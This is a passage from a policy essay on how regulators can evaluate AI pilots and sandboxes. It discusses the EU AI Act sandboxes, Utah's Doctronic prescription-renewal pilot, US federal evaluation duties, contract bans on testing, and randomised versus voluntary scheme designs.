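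Allen argues that policymakers should be wary of copying the sandbox model for AI. She shows more convincingly that the evidence on sandboxes is thin than that they do harm. She cites research on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms, where regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused serious harm. Regulators may well behave the same way outside sandboxes.

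She also suggests that offices that advise firms without relaxing any rules could do much of the same work more cheaply. A 2019 report by a UN adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. Advice can settle what the law requires, but to learn how a product affects its users, a regulator needs to run some kind of live test and measure the right things during it.

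### The EU's AI sandboxes

Under the EU's AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. Authorities will not fine a participating firm for breaching the Act as long as it follows their guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for damage to other people. Ahern (2025), a law professor in Dublin, writes that firms may stay away because they may worry about confidentiality, the sandbox cannot relax the legal rules, and taking part does not create a presumption that the product complies with the Act.

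The European Parliamentary Research Service, in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), warns that firms may choose the country with the least strict sandbox. If they do, differences in results between countries would partly reflect which firms chose each country.

For now, firms have little choice of sandbox. In May 2026, three months before the original deadline for setting one up, only one of the 27 EU member states, Spain, had a sandbox running. It has hosted 12 high-risk systems, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). EU negotiators agreed that month to move the deadline to August 2027, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that the Council of the EU adopted the amending law on 29 June.

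The European Commission's draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes would produce a good deal of documentation. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority running each sandbox would agree a plan with each participant, covering objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards, and would write an exit report at the end to capture lessons for regulators. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that exit reports cover activities, results and learning outcomes. Authorities would also publish annual reports.

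These documents would record what happened in the sandbox, which is different from evaluating outcomes. An exit report on a hiring program could show that the program met its accuracy target without showing whether employers who use it hire better people or reject more disabled applicants than before. The plan is the natural place to add a comparison group because the authority has to agree to the firm's methods.

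On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. The recommendation encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It is unlikely to do much for AI, because the proposal behind it was non-binding, according to Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), and was meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law.

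### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for companies that apply. In January 2026 it began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce argues that such agreements let the state collect data on AI's real effects before it changes the law permanently.

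The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report for 12 months how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often doctors who reviewed those decisions agreed with them, and what users complained about. Doctronic must also report any harm to a patient's health that it becomes aware of. The monthly reports must include "impact analyses", which the main terms do not define. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so a company could leave if its results were disappointing.

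About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most outcome measures to later phases, once it knew more about safety. Assessing safety first is sensible, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal at that point. The safety record therefore covers the AI and a clinician working together, and is a poor guide to what will happen when the AI works alone.

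The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledges in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April with concerns about the pilot. The state later released five months of results. According to TechTarget's summary, clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations in most cases.

Agreement with doctors is a weak measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a prescription renewal, and a careful doctor would refuse 30 of them. A program that approved every request would agree with the doctor 97% of the time but catch none of the 30 unsafe requests. The state should ask what share of unsafe requests the system catches. Agreement will also overstate the AI's accuracy if the reviewing clinicians see its recommendation before deciding.

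The most important outcome is probably whether patients go without their medicine. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that people not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Utah could use an encouragement design to test whether the service helps. Among patients whose prescriptions are running out, pharmacies would tell a random half about the service, and the state would compare refill records for the two halves.

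A Texas law lets firms test AI systems for up to 36 months, with quarterly reports on performance, risks and benefits, according to the law firm Ogletree. In 2026 the state had still not appointed the AI council that the law also created, GovTech reported.

### Duties that governments already have

A government does not need volunteers to evaluate the AI it uses itself. In the United States, the main rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memo M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems under realistic conditions before deployment. Agencies must also assess each system's expected benefits and risks, have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps in that assessment, and monitor the system in use.

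In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) consider the budget office's recent memos the most concrete requirements of this kind in federal law, but note that each new administration can rescind them. They also argue that the usual methods, such as benchmarks, impact assessments and audits, cannot show what effect a system has.

They argue that older laws already give agencies the authority and the duty to do better. A 1993 law on government performance requires agencies to set goals, measure results and compare the two. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of significant programmes, and the budget office's guidance on that law treats randomised trials and similar designs as the gold standard for measuring impact. Purchasing rules let agencies demand prototypes and tests, and require suppliers to keep evidence that their products meet the contract.

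Agencies have made little use of these laws to evaluate AI. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 uses of AI in 2024 that affected people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers, but its 2025 evaluation plan does not mention AI. The latest plans of the Social Security Administration, the Department of Justice and several other agencies do not mention it either. Existing law gives agencies ample power to evaluate AI, but it probably does not require them to evaluate any particular system, because the Evidence Act lets them decide which programmes are significant.

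Agencies also choose their own measures. Homeland Security reported that its system for flagging travellers and cargo as possible threats beat its targets on every measure. Those measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not accuracy or false alarms.

Ho and colleagues describe a better approach, a randomised trial with Colorado's labour department of a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results looked better than in earlier periods, but it saved no time relative to the comparison group. A pilot without that group would probably have been judged a success. The tool may have had a different benefit, since decisions seemed to vary less between staff.

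### Contracts that forbid testing

A supplier can use its contract terms to block an evaluation. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI product when it noticed that the terms prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The supplier removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been a standard clause that nobody felt strongly about. One case does not show how common such clauses are, but a buyer who accepts one gives up the easiest way to learn whether the product works.

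M-25-22, a memo from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies' AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. The contracts also cannot stop an agency from sharing a supplier's test results internally. Ho and colleagues want OMB to confirm that "internally" includes outside evaluators whom the agency hires. They also want Congress and OMB to make bans on testing unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

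Suppliers have a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from copying their products, but a confidentiality clause protects that interest without forbidding tests. A regulator could require suppliers to remove bans on testing from their contracts before it approves a product. Otherwise, private buyers would have to refuse those bans themselves. This requirement is one of the cheapest steps a regulator could take, because nobody has to run an evaluation.

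### The argument for making evaluation a condition of permission

A stronger rule would let a firm deploy a high-stakes AI system widely only if somebody evaluates its effects, and the permission would expire if the results did not arrive by a set date. The argument for this rule has three premises: that volunteers' results mislead, that better evidence is available at an acceptable cost, and that this evidence arrives in time to change a decision.

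A rough calculation shows how these premises fit together. Let $r$ be the chance that an evaluation would reverse the regulator's decision and $g$ the monthly gain from the reversal. Let $T$ be the number of months the system would otherwise stay in use, $t$ the number of months until the results arrive, and $C$ the cost of the evaluation. If people use the system in the meantime, the evaluation is worthwhile when

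$$r\,g\,(T-t)>C$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a reversal worth £100,000 a month, and the system would stay in use for 36 months. Results that take 12 months are worth £720,000 on average, which justifies an evaluation costing £500,000. If they take 24 months, they are worth only £360,000, less than the evaluation costs.

There is strong evidence that volunteers' results mislead, but an opponent can accept it and still argue that an error matters only if it changes the decision. Forecasts from early trials of Opower's energy letter were too high, but the letter still saved electricity at every site. A regulator deciding only whether to permit the letter would therefore have made the right decision from the early results, and $r$ in the calculation would have been close to zero.

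This is a good objection for optional products whose worst result is a small benefit. It doesn't hold for systems that may help volunteers but harm others, as the carotid artery operation may have done once it spread beyond selected hospitals. A regulator will not always know beforehand which kind of product it is dealing with, but it can still require evaluation where a product could plausibly make people worse off, for example if patients rely on an app and call for help too late.

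Trials can be expensive. A small company could not afford one like the trial with novices in biology laboratories, but a large company could, so requiring the same trials of every company might protect large ones from competition. However, much of the expense comes from recruiting people and collecting new data, and a trial can often use data that an organisation already collects, as UW Health's did. Regulators could also match the requirement to the stakes. Ho and colleagues suggest basic performance measures for every government AI project, continuing quality checks for more demanding ones, and randomised trials for the most important.

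The more serious objection is that a compulsory evaluation may produce paperwork instead of evidence. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that, under the 1993 performance law, agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. A company whose permission depends on the result has a stronger reason to choose an easy measure, a weak comparison group or a favourable set of clinics. The cost is therefore acceptable only if someone other than the company makes those choices. Because no affordable trial will detect rare harms, the rule would also have to be combined with reporting of incidents and of the amount of use.

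The hardest problem is that trials take time. The results of the trial in the Wisconsin court came too late to affect the county's decision, and AI products change much faster than bail rules. A regulator could refuse permission until the results arrive, but people who would benefit from the system would have to wait for it. Provisional permission avoids the delay, but people may come to support the system in the meantime and make the permission hard to withdraw.

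An automatic expiry date on permission is a partial solution, because the regulator does not have to make a difficult decision to withdraw it and the company has a reason to finish the evaluation quickly. The regulator can also set the measure of success and the threshold for renewal when it grants permission. This works best for effects that appear within months. For slower ones, such as missed cancers, the regulator would need either a long provisional period or a surrogate outcome it has good reason to trust.

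In response to the worry that evaluation will slow innovation, Ho and colleagues argue that it could speed up the spread of products that work, since buyers would have better evidence than marketing. This is plausible, but they offer no data for it. The argument for a mandatory rule doesn't depend on this claim, because some delay is worth accepting when a system affects many people who did not choose it. Little delay is justified for a system that helps office staff who can stop using it whenever they like.

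### Who evaluates and who pays

Neither the company nor its regulator is a neutral judge of a pilot. Allen argues that a regulator can become a "cheerleader" for the firms it admits to a sandbox, and that regulators who learn about a technology mainly from the industry tend to adopt the industry's view. In Utah, the office that negotiated the agreement also reports on the pilot's progress, and most of its figures come from the company. The figures may be accurate, but outsiders have few ways to check them.

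Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with environmental auditors in India as evidence that independent third parties report more truthfully. They propose an AI evaluation body modelled on MDRC, a non-profit research organisation that the Ford Foundation and federal agencies helped to create in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. They also propose a foundation-backed fund to cover the early costs of evaluations that agencies struggle to pay for.

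Public money for evaluation has been scarce and insecure. The commission behind the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies set aside a small share of each programme's budget for evaluation, but Congress left this out of the Act. The Treasury Department has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five dedicated full-time evaluators. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small federal team that had completed more than 120 evaluations across government since 2015, no longer exists under the second Trump administration.

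For private products, it is probably best for firms to pay a fee to the regulator, which then assigns and pays the evaluator. A company that pays an evaluator directly can replace one whose results it dislikes. The evaluator would still depend on the regulator, which may want its pilots to succeed as much as Chinese officials wanted theirs to. The regulator should therefore publish the measures and the method before the pilot starts, and give other researchers access to the data afterwards. Foundation funding removes the dependence on the regulator, but foundations may stop paying or favour certain questions.

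### Four kinds of scheme compared

The invented pilot of an AI system for urgent scans is useful for comparing what regulators learn from different schemes. Of 100 hospitals, 40 volunteered. The system raised the share of scans reported within an hour by an average of 8 percentage points at those 40 hospitals and 2 points at the other 60.

| Scheme | What the ministry learns | What it still does not know |
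|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The 40 participants average 80.5% with AI | How much of this the AI caused |
| Voluntary, with required data | Participants rose by 8 points, from 72.5% | Whether something else caused the rise, and what would happen at the other 60 |
| Randomised entry among applicants | The AI caused a gain of 8 points among volunteers | What would happen at the other 60 |
| Mandatory participation for a random half of all hospitals | The average gain is 4.4 points, and much less at hospitals like the 60 | Whether hospitals would do better or worse if they had chosen to join |

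Supporters of purely voluntary schemes see them as a way to learn while a technology is still changing. The regulator can watch where risks appear before it writes permanent rules, companies get advice and some legal certainty, and nobody is forced to take part. These are real advantages when a regulator does not yet know what to measure. At that stage, one detailed account of an unexpected failure may be more useful than a precise average. The scheme works poorly when officials use the participants' results to decide what everybody else should do.

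Regulators can require companies to share data in exchange for relief from the rules, as Utah and Texas do. The case for this is that the relief is valuable, so the public is entitled to something in return. Companies also hold facts that a regulator cannot get elsewhere, and they have agreed to the terms. What the regulator learns depends heavily on what it asks for, so it should request results from before the pilot, data on participants who leave, and the amount of use. American rules on crash reports do not require companies to report the amount of use.

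Supporters of randomised entry argue that it is fair as well as useful for gathering evidence. If more firms apply than a sandbox can take, a lottery among the qualified applicants addresses Allen's complaint that regulators pick winners, and the losing applicants form a comparison group. The regulator would have to require all applicants to provide data as a condition of entering the lottery.

But a lottery among firms needs many firms. If 24 had applied for the 12 places in Spain's sandbox, a trial could have reliably detected only effects of about 1.15 standard deviations or more, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section. That is a very large effect. Such a lottery would also measure the effect of being in the sandbox, not the effect of any product. To evaluate a product, the regulator should ask each firm to randomise among its own users or customers, which is feasible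 even if only one firm applies.

Supporters of mandatory participation argue that the organisations most likely to refuse are often the ones a regulator most needs to learn about. Compulsion also stops participants from leaving when they start losing money, and puts competing firms under the same burden. Medicare's hip and knee reform gave good evidence because it began as mandatory in randomly chosen areas. Requiring everyone to take part at once would remove the comparison group. A mandate also imposes costs on unwilling organisations, which may put in little effort, and the regulator may need new legal powers.

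A scheme can be voluntary for some parties and mandatory for others, as in Medicare's WISeR model. In June 2025, Medicare invited technology companies to apply to use AI to check whether certain treatments were necessary before Medicare paid for them. Doctors in six states who provide those treatments cannot avoid the checks, but they can choose between asking for approval in advance and having their claims reviewed before payment. Self-selection therefore affects which companies take part, but has much less effect on which doctors and patients do.

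An evaluator could compare the six states with others, although six is a small number and states differ in many ways. Spending alone would be a bad measure because it would also fall if the AI led to refusals of care that patients needed. The companies would then earn more, since they get a share of the money that Medicare saves. An evaluator would need to track the health of patients whose treatment Medicare did not approve and compare it with that of similar patients in other states.

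A regulator that lacks the power or political support to compel everyone can compromise by randomising among volunteers and also recruiting a small random sample of those who declined. The health ministry could offer 15 of the 60 reluctant hospitals, chosen at random, money and extra staff to take part, then compare them with the remaining 45. Some of the 15 would still refuse, and the estimate would be imprecise and include the effect of the extra help. But it could show that the 8-point effect found among volunteers was far too high for the others.
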